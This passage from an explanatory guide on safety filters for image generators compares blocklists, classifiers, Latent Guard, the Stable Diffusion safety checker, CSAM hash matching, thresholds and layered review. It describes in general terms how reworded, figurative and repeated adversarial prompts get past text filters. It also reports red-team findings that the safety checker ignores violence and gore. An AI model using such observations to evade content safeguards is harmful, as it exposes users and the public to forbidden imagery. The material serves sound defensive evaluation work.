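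### When labelers disagree

NIST's worry that labelers disagree applies to every learned filter. Suppose ten people label "a boxer with a bloody nose" and six call it a violation. With the logarithmic penalty described above, the classifier minimizes its error by scoring that prompt 0.6. This score summarizes the labelers' opinions reasonably well, but whoever sets the threshold still decides whether the prompt is blocked.

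A clearer policy often helps. The company can have two people label the same few hundred prompts, review their disagreements and add a rule or an example to settle each kind. If they still disagree on prompts about boxers, the company should probably send those to a reviewer. OpenAI's information about its moderation model mentions expert labels but not how often the experts agreed, so developers can't tell how much of the model's error comes from unclear cases.

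When a language model reads the policy, somebody still has to decide the correct answers to test it, and gpt-oss-safeguard's 46.3% accuracy measures agreement with such answers. Disagreements are easier to fix with this method, though, because staff can change the policy wording that caused them instead of relabeling thousands of examples.

Language models can also speed up the labeling. For T2I-RiskyPrompt, OpenAI's GPT-4o proposed a category for each prompt, and then people checked it. But people who see a plausible answer first may accept it too easily. The company could have someone label a small sample without seeing the model's suggestions, to find out how often this happens.

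### Differences between languages and groups

Learned filters can perform very unevenly across languages. In OpenAI's tests across 40 languages, its 2024 moderation model outperformed the previous version in 98% of them. Its score in Telugu, an Indian language with tens of millions of speakers, was 6.4 times as high. The score was a form of AUPRC (area under the precision-recall curve), which can't exceed 1, so the earlier model can't have scored above about 0.16 in Telugu. Developers who relied on that earlier model to filter Telugu text had very little protection.

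The new model performs better in Polish, Vietnamese and several other languages than the old model did in English, which answers the objection for those languages. For Telugu, a developer can't tell from a large relative gain how many violations the model still misses, and so needs a test set written by Telugu speakers.

There is less evidence about policy checks. OpenAI tested the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model on general-knowledge questions in 14 languages. At its highest reasoning setting, the model answered 83.5% correctly in German but 60.2% in Yoruba. OpenAI notes that this isn't a moderation test, but a model that is weaker in Yoruba will probably make more mistakes when it applies a policy to Yoruba prompts.

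#### Correcting bias in the training data

Classifiers can learn to associate a group's name with abuse, as Google's Perspective API did. OpenAI tried to counter this with training sentences built from templates such as "[subject] is selfish." Filling the gap with a demographic group made a hateful example, and filling it with a random object, such as "black blanket," made a safe one, to teach the classifier that the word "black" isn't hateful by itself. Adding 69,000 such examples to the training data for an earlier version of the classifier raised its average AUPRC on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551. OpenAI reports that the examples reduced bias "to some degree" but doesn't say by how much.

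These templates train the model on insults, which matter less for pictures. An image company could write its own pairs, such as "two men kissing under the mistletoe" and "a man and a woman kissing under the mistletoe," and compare the scores. If the first scores much higher for sexual content, the company can add more harmless prompts like it to the training data and retrain. Developers should run the same test on policy checks, since the language-model filters that Stranisci and colleagues audited were biased too.

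Developers can find unequal refusals by comparing pairs of prompts, but unequal recall is harder to find because measuring it requires forbidden material from every group. Rodriguez and colleagues argue that other companies should follow OpenAI in publishing recall by group, even though such figures invite criticism. They cite research in which greater transparency reduced racial bias in other kinds of image recognition. They also warn that US racial categories don't measure physical appearance, so a breakdown by race may miss differences that affect the classifier.

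### Explaining a refusal

OpenAI's moderation model identifies the category of a violation but, unlike a blocklist, not the words responsible. Telling a user that a prompt scored 0.7 for violence is better than a generic refusal, though it doesn't help much with rewriting the prompt.

A policy check may not solve this problem, even though it writes out its reasoning. OpenAI warns that the reasoning of gpt-oss-safeguard can contain invented material, including language that doesn't reflect the developer's policy. For example, the model might refuse the zombie bride by citing a nonexistent ban on weddings. If the company passed that explanation on to the customer, it would misinform them about its own rules.

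Developers can check a model's explanation for a refusal by changing the detail it mentions. If the explanation cites a knife, staff can replace the knife with a spoon and submit the prompt again. A second refusal suggests that the knife wasn't the whole reason. The same test works for classifiers. It is practical for appeals but would be too slow and expensive for every refused prompt. The written explanation can still help staff find ambiguous sentences in the policy, as long as they treat it as a clue.

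### Requests that only hint

Learned filters handle unfamiliar words better than blocklists do, because a prompt can keep much of its meaning when the wording changes. In *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, the text classifier caught many reworded prompts that the word list had missed. It did much worse with figurative prompts, which only implied the forbidden subject.

A language model might do better here, since it can reason about what a described scene would look like. OpenAI recommends gpt-oss-safeguard for subtle subjects that are difficult for smaller classifiers. But neither T2I-RiskyPrompt nor Qi and colleagues tested it, so its advantage on indirect image prompts is plausible but unproven. A stricter policy could also lead the model to refuse harmless prompts. If it checks every prompt for a hidden meaning, it may refuse "a couple watching fireworks from their bed" because fireworks are a familiar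 metaphor for sex.

Adding indirect prompts to a classifier's training set helps it catch similar ones, and SafeGuider's low miss rates may partly reflect its 8,585 such examples. The company would have to keep collecting new examples as people find other ways to hint. It would also need to include harmless figurative prompts, or the classifier could start refusing poetry.

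## Filters that match a list of concepts by meaning

A developer can also combine a list of forbidden concepts with a trained model that checks whether a prompt is about any of them. If the birthday-card company lists "gunfight," such a filter can block "two cowboys firing revolvers at each other," which an ordinary word list would miss.

### Comparing meanings with numbers

These filters use an encoder, a trained model that converts text into a fixed-length list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings usually get similar embeddings. The text encoder in early versions of Stable Diffusion comes from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on pictures and their captions.

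The usual measure of how closely two embeddings match is cosine similarity:

cosine similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

The top half multiplies the two embeddings number by number and adds up the products. The bottom half multiplies their lengths, each of which is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers. The fraction equals 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite.

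Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but two are enough for an invented example. Suppose the embedding for "gunfight" is (3, 4), which has a length of 5:

| Prompt | Embedding | Calculation | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cowboys firing revolvers at each other | (4, 3) | (12 + 12) ÷ (5 × 5) | 0.96 |
| A panda eating bamboo shoots | (12, −5) | (36 − 20) ÷ (5 × 13) | 0.25 |

With a threshold of 0.8, the filter blocks the cowboys and allows the panda.

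Real prompts are harder to separate. In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) had a language model rewrite prompts in five English dialects and compared the CLIP embeddings. For risky prompts, the similarity between the original and rewritten versions ranged from 0.70 to 0.97, while two different prompts from the same category scored 0.41. For harmless prompts, the gap was much smaller, with rewritten versions scoring 0.61 to 0.75 and different prompts scoring 0.56.

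### How Latent Guard works

Plain cosine similarity is also weaker when it compares a whole prompt with a single concept, because the prompt's other words affect its embedding too. In "a man gets murdered," only the last word relates to murder. In *Latent Guard*, Liu, Khakzar and colleagues (2024) trained a small extra layer to correct for this and left the generator's text encoder unchanged. The layer has about 1.3 million parameters, compared with the encoder's 63 million.

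For each concept on the list, the layer gives every word or part of a word in the prompt a weight:

weights = softmax(QKᵀ ÷ √d)

Q comes from the concept, K comes from the prompt, and d is the size of the embeddings (128 here). Softmax turns the results into positive weights that add up to 1. When checking for "murder," the layer might give "murdered" a weight of 0.9 and divide the rest among "a," "man" and "gets." It then uses the weights to combine the words into a single embedding. Because the weights depend on the concept, the same prompt gets a different embedding for each entry on the list.

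#### Training data and objective

Liu and colleagues knew of no public dataset that matched prompts to harmful concepts, so they used a language model to make one. The model generated 723 concepts, wrote short captions containing them, and then rewrote each caption to remove the harm. For example, "a man gets murdered" might become "a man gets kissed." The training set covered 578 of the concepts, with 32,528 unsafe prompts and as many safe ones. They used the other 145 concepts for testing.

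The training method is contrastive, which means that the layer learns from matches and mismatches together. It should place "murder" close to "a man gets murdered" and far from the safe version, from other safe prompts and from unsafe prompts about other concepts. In its standard form, the penalty for one concept is:

penalty = −log[e^(s₊/τ) ÷ (e^(s₊/τ) + Σe^(s₋/τ))]

Here s₊ is the concept's similarity to the matching prompt, each s₋ is its similarity to a mismatched prompt, and τ is a constant that controls how much small differences matter. The penalty shrinks as s₊ increases relative to the s₋ values.

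When Liu and colleagues trained the layer without the safe prompts, its ROC-AUC on prompts that used synonyms fell from 0.914 to 0.607, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

After training, the filter compares each new prompt with every concept on the list and blocks the prompt if its similarity to any concept is above the threshold. The developer can calculate the concepts' embeddings in advance. Checking a prompt against 578 concepts took about a thousandth of a second on a graphics card.

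#### Adding a concept

To add a concept, the developer runs the new word or phrase through the encoder and the layer once and stores the embedding, without retraining anything. Liu and colleagues give the example of adding a new US president's name after an election.

They tested this with the 145 concepts left out of the layer's training. On prompts that named the concept, accuracy was 86.7%, compared with 86.8% for concepts used in training. When they kept only a tenth of the new concepts on the list, accuracy fell to 62.0%, so the filter does depend on its entries. But the same language model had generated both sets of concepts, and they covered similar subjects, so the test gives little evidence about whether a developer could add a logo or a cartoon character this way.

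### Latent Guard against a plain word list

Liu and colleagues compared Latent Guard with a word list containing the same concepts, two ready-made similarity measures and a language model asked to classify each prompt. The table gives the share of prompts that each filter classified correctly. "Explicit" prompts were meant to name the concept, and "reworded" prompts replaced it with a synonym.

| Filter | Training concepts, explicit | Training concepts, reworded | New concepts, explicit | New concepts, reworded |
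|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 80.5% | 54.9% | 89.5% | 48.2% |
| CLIP similarity | 62.8% | 55.7% | 67.2% | 57.2% |
| BERTScore similarity | 63.2% | 54.9% | 73.9% | 59.4% |
| Language model | 74.7% | 76.4% | 74.6% | 75.7% |
| Latent Guard | 86.8% | 82.8% | 86.7% | 82.4% |

About half the prompts were safe, so random guessing would score about 50%. The word list did no better than chance on reworded prompts, but it beat Latent Guard on explicit prompts about new concepts, because word matching works very well when the prompt contains the listed word. Plain CLIP similarity performed poorly, which shows that the trained layer contributes a lot.

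The language model's scores are out of date because the comparison used a small chatbot, with 7 billion parameters, and came before models such as gpt-oss-safeguard. The chatbot took 0.383 seconds per prompt.

Liu and colleagues also trained an ordinary classifier on the same data, with the same design but no list of concepts. On Unsafe Diffusion, a separate collection of prompts, its accuracy was 73.7%, compared with 79.4% for Latent Guard. Checking for named concepts therefore seems to have helped with unfamiliar prompts. But the researchers adjusted Latent Guard's threshold for that collection, which a developer can't do for prompts that users haven't written yet.

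The labels are another reason to treat the accuracy scores with caution. One "unsafe" test prompt describes an alcoholic woman slumped in a chair with an empty bottle, which many services would allow. Two image detectors flagged only 23.2% of the pictures that Stable Diffusion made from one set of the unsafe prompts. The detectors make mistakes with generated images, but such a low rate suggests that the scores mostly measure how well a filter recognizes a subject and are a weaker guide to how many forbidden pictures it would prevent.

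### Later tests and successors

Independent tests have been less favorable. Kim and colleagues ran Latent Guard at its default threshold on 2,216 risky standard-English prompts from *T2I-RiskyPrompt* and on 2,400 harmless prompts. It flagged 37.3% of the risky prompts and 3.8% of the harmless ones, while OpenAI's moderation model flagged 30.0% and 0.2%. If 100 of every 10,000 prompts were forbidden, Latent Guard would catch about 37 of them and wrongly block about 375 acceptable ones, so only about 9% of the prompts it blocked would be forbidden. The risky prompts included logos and cartoon characters, so a longer list of concepts might have caught more.

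For prompts in African American Vernacular English, Latent Guard flagged 52.4% of the risky ones and 8.1% of the harmless ones, so people who write in that dialect could get about twice as many wrong refusals. To check whether any unfamiliar text would have this effect, Kim and colleagues added random typos that moved the embeddings as far as the dialect did. The typos accounted for most of the increase in flagged harmless prompts, but they lowered the detection rate on risky prompts, whereas the dialect raised it. GPT-5.4 wrote the dialect versions, and native speakers might write differently.

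*Harnessing Hyperbolic Geometry for Harmful Prompt Detection and Sanitization* (Maljkovic, Briglia and colleagues, 2026) reports that Latent Guard had 79% precision and 52% recall on ViSU, a collection of paired safe and harmful prompts. The filter also blocked 16% of harmless photo captions from COCO, about four times the rate that Kim and colleagues found for prompts adapted from the same source. The difference in wording may explain part of that gap.

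The researchers' own filter, HyPE, has no list of concepts. It learns a boundary around the embeddings of harmless prompts and blocks anything outside it. HyPE had 98% precision and recall on ViSU and wrongly blocked 1% of the COCO captions. It had an advantage on ViSU because it had learned its boundary from that collection's harmless prompts. Its encoder had also already been exposed to pairs of safe and unsafe examples. On I2P, HyPE caught 66% of harmful prompts, compared with Latent Guard's 35%.

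Other successors have also dropped the list of concepts. *AEIOU* (2024) detects general signs of unsafe content inside the text encoder. *InGuard* (2026) trains a classifier on the encoder's embeddings and tests it with five recent downloadable generators, including Qwen-Image-2512. These filters may be more accurate, but the card company couldn't make them cover Captain Biscuit just by typing in the name.

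### The Stable Diffusion safety checker

The most familiar filter of this kind, Stable Diffusion's safety checker, checks pictures instead of prompts. It uses CLIP, which gives images and text embeddings that software can compare directly. The checker measures how close a finished picture is to a written concept before the user sees the picture.

Hugging Face distributes the checker in its software for running image generators and publishes the code. The checker calculates the picture's CLIP embedding and its cosine similarity to 17 stored concept embeddings, each with its own threshold. If any similarity is above its threshold, the software replaces the picture with a black rectangle.

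The checker also stores three "special care" embeddings. If a picture matches one of them, the checker adds 0.01 to the picture's scores for the 17 main concepts. For example, a similarity of 0.205 would normally fall below a threshold of 0.210, but a special-care match would raise it to 0.215, and the checker would block the picture. Developers can raise all the scores in the same way, though doing so may block more harmless images, according to a comment in the code.

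#### What its makers documented

The code makes the decision rule public, but not the names of the concepts. Developers get only the 17 embeddings, as *DiffGuard* (2024) points out. AIML-TUDA's *Safe Stable Diffusion Model Card*, which covers a modified version of the generator, explains that the concepts are "intentionally hidden" to make the filter harder to reverse-engineer. It also describes the thresholds as hand-engineered. The entries for training data, training procedure and test results in the official CompVis model card all read "More information needed."

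Rando, Paleka and colleagues reverse-engineered Stable Diffusion's safety checker despite the secrecy around it. Their paper, *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, shows that the checker targets sexual content and ignores violence and gore. A developer who relied on the name "safety checker" could easily have assumed that it covered all three. The paper argues that developers should document such filters fully so that others can understand their limits and improve them.

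The missing names also make mistakes hard to explain. Boykis (2022), in *Some notes on the Stable Diffusion safety filter*, asked for a picture of a dolphin and got a black rectangle, with a suggestion to change the prompt or try again. Boykis could conclude that the picture's embedding had come too close to one of the 17 concepts, but not which one.

In *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Schramowski (2023) rejected the checker for image-editing research because of its high false-positive rate, but considered it suitable for warning users about a picture. Replicate, a company that hosts image models, acknowledges that safety checkers can flag harmless pictures. It keeps them on for people who use Stable Diffusion XL and Flux through its website, but lets developers who connect their own software turn them off.

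A developer can compare a picture with learned examples instead of named concepts. Q16, an image filter, works this way. 

*Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) still used Q16. As *T2I-RiskyPrompt* describes it, Q16 learns one set of numbers for risky pictures and another for harmless ones, then classifies a picture by whichever set is closer to it. A developer therefore has no list of subjects to edit.

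### An editable list with less predictable matches

Latent Guard is as convenient to update as a blocklist, because staff can add or remove an entry the same day. They can also see which entry caused a refusal. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests, the closest concept was the correct one for about 93% of unsafe prompts. Like a learned filter, Latent Guard can recognize a synonym that nobody listed.

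The drawback is that staff can't tell just by reading a new entry which prompts it will block. "Gunfight" might also match a water-pistol party or a poster for a Western. The company would have to test the entry on recent prompts, and even then a change to the threshold could alter the results for every concept. Negation may still cause trouble, because the safe training prompts left out the harmful concept altogether. The layer therefore had little opportunity to learn that "a pirate party with no blood" is harmless.

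The encoder may also represent some concepts poorly. Captain Biscuit wasn't in its training data, so it might interpret the name as the ordinary words "captain" and "biscuit". A coded term for child abuse may have an innocent meaning or none at all in that data, which is another reason to keep such terms on an ordinary blocklist. Kim and colleagues left Latent Guard out of their German and Arabic tests because it works only in English.

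Like SafeGuider, Latent Guard may need retraining when the developer changes generators. When Liu and colleagues trained it on the encoder from a later version of Stable Diffusion, accuracy on reworded prompts about new concepts fell from 82.4% to 77.0%. They recommend running a plain word list first, because it takes little compute and catches different prompts, then using Latent Guard to look for rewordings.

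That recommendation comes from the filter's own developers and has no official standing. The Australian and Chinese standards allow methods other than keyword lists and classifiers, so they allow this technique, though neither singles it out. It fits less neatly into NIST's division between blocklists and classifiers, because the developer has both a list to update and a threshold to set. In China, a company probably couldn't count a few hundred concepts as its keyword library, even if they caught more forbidden prompts.

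## Image checks, thresholds and the effect of combining filters

Word lists, classifiers and concept filters all check the prompt before a picture exists. Generators such as Stable Diffusion build each picture from random noise, so the same prompt can produce a harmless picture on one attempt and a forbidden one on the next. *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems* measured this by making ten pictures from each prompt. In the I2P collection, about a third of the pictures were unsafe, but 83% of the prompts produced at least one unsafe picture. A prompt filter gives one answer for all ten pictures, so it is often wrong about some of them.

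Edits also depend on the uploaded photograph, which a text filter can't check. OpenAI (2025) listed the ability to work from an existing image among the new risks of GPT-4o's built-in image generation.

Some people also write prompts to get past text filters. On three sets of such prompts, the word list in the Wukong study had a ROC-AUC between 0.18 and 0.33. Random guessing would give 0.5, so the list tended to rate the prompts that led to unsafe images as safer than the rest. OpenAI's moderation model, which checked only the text, scored between 0.58 and 0.65. A filter that checked the image during generation scored between 0.83 and 0.92.

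### Matching known images

Hash matching is the simplest image check. An ordinary digital fingerprint changes completely if someone alters a single pixel, so child-protection tools use perceptual hashes, which stay nearly the same when a picture changes slightly. A very basic one works like this:

1. Shrink the picture to a grid of 8 by 8 gray squares.
2. Calculate the average brightness of the 64 squares.
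3. Write 1 for each square that is brighter than the average and 0 for each of the others.
4. Compare the 64 digits with those of every known image, and report a match if only a few differ.

A resized or compressed copy might differ from the original in two or three digits, while two unrelated pictures would typically differ in about 32. PhotoDNA and similar tools use more elaborate calculations. The developer has to decide how many differences to allow. A higher limit catches cropped or recolored copies but makes false matches more likely.

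A developer needs both matching software and a list of fingerprints, and OpenAI's *CSAM guidance* notes that some services provide only one. NCMEC, the US reporting center, offers fingerprint lists for known CSAM, other exploitative content and AI-generated CSAM. The Internet Watch Foundation runs a matching service for small businesses that takes little technical skill to install. OpenAI uses fingerprints from its own child safety team and from Thorn's library, according to its *Combating online child sexual exploitation*.

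For an image generator, hash matching is mostly a check on uploads, where it can stop someone from altering a known abuse image. Once a reviewer confirms that a generated picture is illegal, its hash can also go on a list so that other companies can recognize copies.

### Classifying new images

New pictures need an image classifier, such as the one Hive offers with Thorn and describes in *CSAM Detection*. The software converts the picture into an embedding, permanently deletes the picture so that Hive doesn't store illegal material, and then classifies the embedding. It returns a score between 0 and 1 for each class, and the scores add up to 1. Google's tool instead prioritizes pictures for human review by how likely they are to be CSAM.

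Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* counts fewer than five commercial classifiers for new CSAM and argues that their makers have little incentive to publish rigorous tests.

The classifier that OpenAI released in November 2026 is an exception. It has a separate signal for whether the material may be AI-generated, and three companies tested it early. Newsroom America reports that reviewers at fal confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as new CSAM, that one in four flagged cases at invideo AI led to a ban, and that SafetyKit found it detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualize children. These figures measure different things. Fal's is precision for the highest scores only, invideo AI's depends on that company's rules for banning people, and SafetyKit's is recall for one kind of image.

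#### Checking a picture before it is finished

An output filter normally checks the finished picture, so the developer pays to generate pictures that the filter then blocks. Wukong reduces this cost by checking the picture early in the generation process. Stable Diffusion typically removes noise from a picture in 50 steps, and the first few settle most of the layout. In one demonstration, the model received a prompt about a girl covered in blood for the first step only, then a prompt about a dog on the grass for the remaining steps. The finished picture still contained blood.

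Their filter reads the generator's internal numbers at the tenth step and stops generation if it finds signs of forbidden content. It correctly classified 94.5% of examples in the researchers' own collection and 85.8% in I2P, which they had not used for training. Based on the times they report for each stage, stopping at step 10 takes roughly a quarter as long as generating the whole image.

The method requires access to the generator's internals. A birthday-card company that rents a generator from another firm couldn't use this method, and would have to check finished pictures or rely on the supplier's checks.

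### OpenAI's tests of Images 2.5

OpenAI's September 2026 system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 also gives results by subject for its test with prompts designed to produce forbidden images. OpenAI compared two versions of the new generator, Sunburst and Flare, with the older Images 2.0, and used software to judge the results.

| Subject of the prompts | Sunburst: harmless picture | Sunburst: blocked | Sunburst: unsafe picture shown | Flare: unsafe picture shown | Images 2.0: unsafe picture shown |
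|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 1.41% | 1.64% |
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 1.04% | 2.07% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% | 0.36% | 0.36% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 1.93% | 1.93% |
| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 2.56% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% | 1.13% | 1.51% |
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% | 0.71% | 1.06% |
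| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% | 2.54% | 2.54% |
| Wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 3.27% | 2.45% |
| Other | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% | 1.53% | 2.08% |

Sexual content and wrongdoing are at opposite extremes. Sexual prompts rarely led to a harmless picture, so safety depended almost entirely on the filters, which blocked 99.4% of the attempts that didn't produce one. Sunburst turned most wrongdoing prompts, violent or not, into harmless pictures, but the filters blocked only 78% of the remaining attempts. One likely reason is that nudity is visible in a picture, while a diagram of a lock or a chemical reaction may help a criminal only if certain details are right. Both percentages could overstate how well the filters work, because some of the blocked prompts might have led to harmless pictures anyway.

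The improvement over Images 2.0 may be due to chance. OpenAI compared the systems with a McNemar test, which uses only the prompts where two systems had different outcomes, and found no statistically significant difference in the share of unsafe pictures shown, overall or in any category. The counts behind the percentages are small. OpenAI doesn't publish the number of prompts in each category, but the results for sexual content fit a set of 193 prompts, in which Sunburst let through one unsafe picture, Flare two and Images 2.0 four.

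Results from different system cards are also hard to compare. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), published in April, reports that 27 of 3,112 test pictures (0.87%) were unsafe and undetected. Five months later, the card for the newer model put the figure for Images 2.0 at 1.64%. OpenAI doesn't explain the change, which could come from different grading, safeguards or prompts. Developers should therefore compare systems only within one card. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page shows that the company has since released Images 2.6, with its own system card, so the table describes the previous version.

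The 2.5 card doesn't report how often requests are wrongly blocked, and a system that refused every request would have a perfect 0% in the last three columns of the table.

### How much a second filter adds

OpenAI advises developers of higher-risk products to layer several kinds of detection. Developers usually do this by blocking a request if any filter flags it. Each added filter can catch requests that the others missed, but it also adds its own false positives.

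Suppose one filter has recall r₁ and false-positive rate f₁, and another has r₂ and f₂. If their errors are independent, a forbidden request gets through only when both filters miss it, so the miss rates multiply:

combined recall = 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)

An acceptable request gets through only if both filters allow it:

combined false-positive rate = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)

Further filters add further factors to each product. When the false-positive rates are small, the combined rate is close to their sum.

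A hypothetical service receives a million prompts, of which 1,000 are forbidden. Its classifier has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. The developer is considering two blocklists. The broad one includes many ambiguous words and has 40% recall and a 0.5% false-positive rate. The narrow one includes only distinctive terms and has 10% recall and a 0.001% false-positive rate.

| Filters | Forbidden prompts blocked | Acceptable prompts blocked | Precision |
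|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| Classifier and broad list | 940 | 14,935 | 5.9% |
| Classifier and narrow list | 910 | 10,000 | 8.3% |

When added to the classifier, the broad list catches 40 more forbidden prompts and adds about 4,945 wrongful blocks, or roughly 124 for each extra catch. The narrow list catches 10 more and adds about 10 wrongful blocks. The broad list catches 400 forbidden prompts by itself, but the classifier already blocks 360 of them, so testing the list alone could make it look more valuable than it is.

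Whether 40 more catches justify 4,945 wrongful blocks depends on how serious the harm is. Before adding the broad list, the developer should also measure how many extra wrongful blocks result from lowering the classifier's threshold until the classifier catches 940 forbidden prompts. If the number is below 4,945, the list isn't worth adding.

#### When errors overlap

Real filters don't make independent errors. Two filters that check the same words will often miss the same figurative prompt. In the worked example, the broad list could add anywhere from 0 to 100 catches. It adds none if the classifier already blocks every prompt the list matches, and 100 if the list matches every prompt the classifier misses.

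Overlap has the opposite effect on acceptable prompts. If both filters wrongly block the same nursing diagrams, the second adds few new refusals, although the nurses who request those diagrams are still refused. The broad list could add anywhere from zero to 4,995 wrongful blocks.

The Images 2.0 card provides data for checking the formula against a real system. OpenAI had an AI grader judge each test picture ten times and used the consensus to decide which ones broke its policy. It recorded whether the prompt check and the image check would each have caught each of these pictures. In "thinking" mode, the generator can reason about a request before drawing.

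| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures that broke the policy | 685 of 3,112 | 464 of 6,944 |
| Caught by the prompt check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Caught by the image check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Caught by either, if errors were independent | 97.1% | 88.0% |
| Caught by either, as measured | 96.1% | 87.5% |

The formula is slightly optimistic. In standard mode it predicts about 20 missed pictures, and OpenAI found 27. The amount of overlap can be expressed as a correlation, ρ, between the two filters' misses. If m₁ and m₂ are the miss rates, then:

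share that both miss = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

A ρ of 0 means the misses are independent, and a ρ of 1 with equal miss rates would mean both filters miss exactly the same pictures. OpenAI's figures give a ρ of about 0.08 in standard mode and 0.02 in thinking mode, so the overlap is small. That makes sense because one filter checks the prompt and the other checks the picture. Two text filters would probably overlap more, so a developer who already has a prompt classifier has good reason to spend money on an output filter before a second prompt classifier.

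Both checks caught a smaller share of unsafe pictures in thinking mode, but the final share of unsafe pictures was almost the same, at 0.87% in standard mode and 0.84% in thinking mode. In thinking mode, the generator turned more of the forbidden requests into harmless pictures, and the few violations that remained were apparently harder to detect. A filter's recall therefore depends on what reaches it, and a developer who changes the generator should measure recall again.

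#### Repeated attempts

Repeated attempts also raise a user's chance of getting an unsafe picture. If each adversarial prompt has a 1.09% chance of producing one, as with Sunburst, forty independent attempts have about a 35% chance of producing at least one. One person's attempts at one kind of picture aren't independent, so the true figure could be much lower or higher. Even a filter with a very low failure rate needs limits on how often someone can try again, and OpenAI recommends rate limits and account controls for products with greater exposure to abuse.

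### Setting thresholds by the harm

A developer can choose a threshold by comparing the cost of each mistake. Let p be the probability that a request is forbidden, M the harm of letting a forbidden one through, and W the harm of blocking an acceptable one. Blocking is the better choice when the expected harm of allowing the request, pM, is greater than the expected harm of refusing it, (1 − p)W. That gives a threshold:

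block if p > W ÷ (W + M)

If the card company considers a gory picture three times as bad as a wrongful refusal, it should block at 0.25. If it considers a sexual picture of a child at least 999 times as bad, it should block at 0.001 or lower. Nobody can measure such ratios exactly, but a company that writes them down has to explain why the thresholds for two categories are the same or different.

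The formula works only with calibrated scores, and scores calibrated on a test set full of violations will be too high for ordinary traffic. The company can correct this by having people label a sample of its own requests at several score levels.

A single threshold can also protect some people less than others. For example, OpenAI's CSAM classifier protects Black children less than other children. Rodriguez and colleagues argue that published error rates help organizations decide where to set thresholds and when to involve human reviewers. A company that knew about this gap could lower its threshold to catch more of the missed images, but this would cause more false alarms for everyone. Separate thresholds for each race would require software to guess a child's race, and it would sometimes guess wrong, so better training data is probably the right solution.

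### Human review

Reporting a person to the police should require a higher threshold than blocking a picture, because a wrong report of child abuse can be devastating, while a wrongly blocked picture is a nuisance. In fal's test, 28% of even the high-confidence flags were not confirmed by reviewers as new CSAM.

A developer could block a prompt if either filter fires, but send the account to a reviewer only if both do. With the invented classifier and broad list, both would fire on 360 of the forbidden prompts and, if their errors were independent, on about 50 of the acceptable ones. Nearly 88% of the cases sent to reviewers would then be real violations. In practice the share would be lower, because sex-education and medical prompts can easily set off both filters.

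Reviewers can't check every blocked prompt. The hypothetical classifier blocks 10,890 prompts in a million, which one person would need about 91 hours to review at 30 seconds each. At the 4 billion images a week that OpenAI reports, one wrongful block for every thousand images would mean 4 million refusals a week, and reviewing them at the same pace would take more than 800 people working full time.

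OpenAI's guidance therefore recommends human review of high-confidence or high-severity signals, with tools that limit reviewers' exposure to harmful material. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) explains that an organization must have a way to review flagged content and report it to NCMEC before OpenAI approves its access to the CSAM classifier. ROOST's free tool, Coop, does both, so a small company doesn't have to pay for a review system.

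### Appeals and adjustable strictness

Companies differ in what they offer people after a wrongful block. Stability AI acknowledges that its filters sometimes flag pictures when the user didn't ask for or intend anything inappropriate. It blurs the picture or refuses to make it, and doesn't charge for blurred pictures. It asks customers to report mistakes through a support form and uses the reports to improve the filters. Customers can also ask to use their own safeguards in place of the company's.

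OpenAI gives developers more detail about each refusal. *API Issue*, a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, includes an error message that lists the category, "sexual," the stage, "output," and a reference number for contacting support. If a filter blocked the finished picture at the output stage, the same prompt might succeed on another attempt, but a prompt that failed the input check needs different wording. Automatic retries would also give a malicious user more chances to get past the filter.

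Developers who use OpenAI's image models through its API can also choose how strict moderation is. In the forum discussion, one developer had set moderation to "low" and asked for a television workout show with two women in goth makeup and leotards, described as "non-sexual." An output filter still blocked the result, although the same prompt produced an image in ChatGPT. Another user had trouble with "a woman getting ready for a party," and a third reported never having the problem. These complaints show that a lenient setting doesn't turn off the output filter, but they don't establish how often such blocks happen.

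The first developer had asked for six pictures and received none. It's unclear whether one flagged picture was enough to cancel the whole batch, but a service that works this way wrongly rejects batches more often than single pictures. If each picture has a 2% chance of being wrongly flagged, a batch of six would have an 11.4% chance of failing if the flags were independent. The real figure would be lower, because pictures from one prompt look alike and tend to pass or fail together.

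Adjustable strictness makes sense for lawful content whose acceptability depends on the product. For example, a studio drawing storyboards for a horror film needs to show more blood than a company selling birthday cards. CSAM is illegal regardless of the product, so the strictness of its filter should not be adjustable.

### Measuring over-refusal

Researchers call the blocking of harmless requests over-refusal. *OVERT* (2025) measures it in image generators. It contains 4,600 harmless prompts that look risky, written by an automated process, and a companion set of 1,785 unsafe prompts, across nine categories. A developer who runs both sets can see whether a stricter filter catches more violations or only blocks more harmless requests.

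Like OpenAI's adversarial prompts, the harmless prompts in *OVERT* are deliberately difficult, so a generator that refuses 20% of them might refuse a far smaller share of ordinary requests. The test is better for comparing two filters than for estimating how many customers a company turns away.

A company can make that estimate from its own records. In the worked example, the classifier blocks 10,890 prompts. If staff read a random 500 of them and judge 92% acceptable, the company can estimate that it wrongly blocked about 10,000 prompts in a million, or 1%. Missed violations are much harder to find. Only about one in 9,900 of the allowed prompts is forbidden, so staff would have to read tens of thousands to find a handful. Wrongful blocking is therefore the easier error rate for a large service to measure, but OpenAI's card omits it.

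## What developers have built, and how far guidance shaped it

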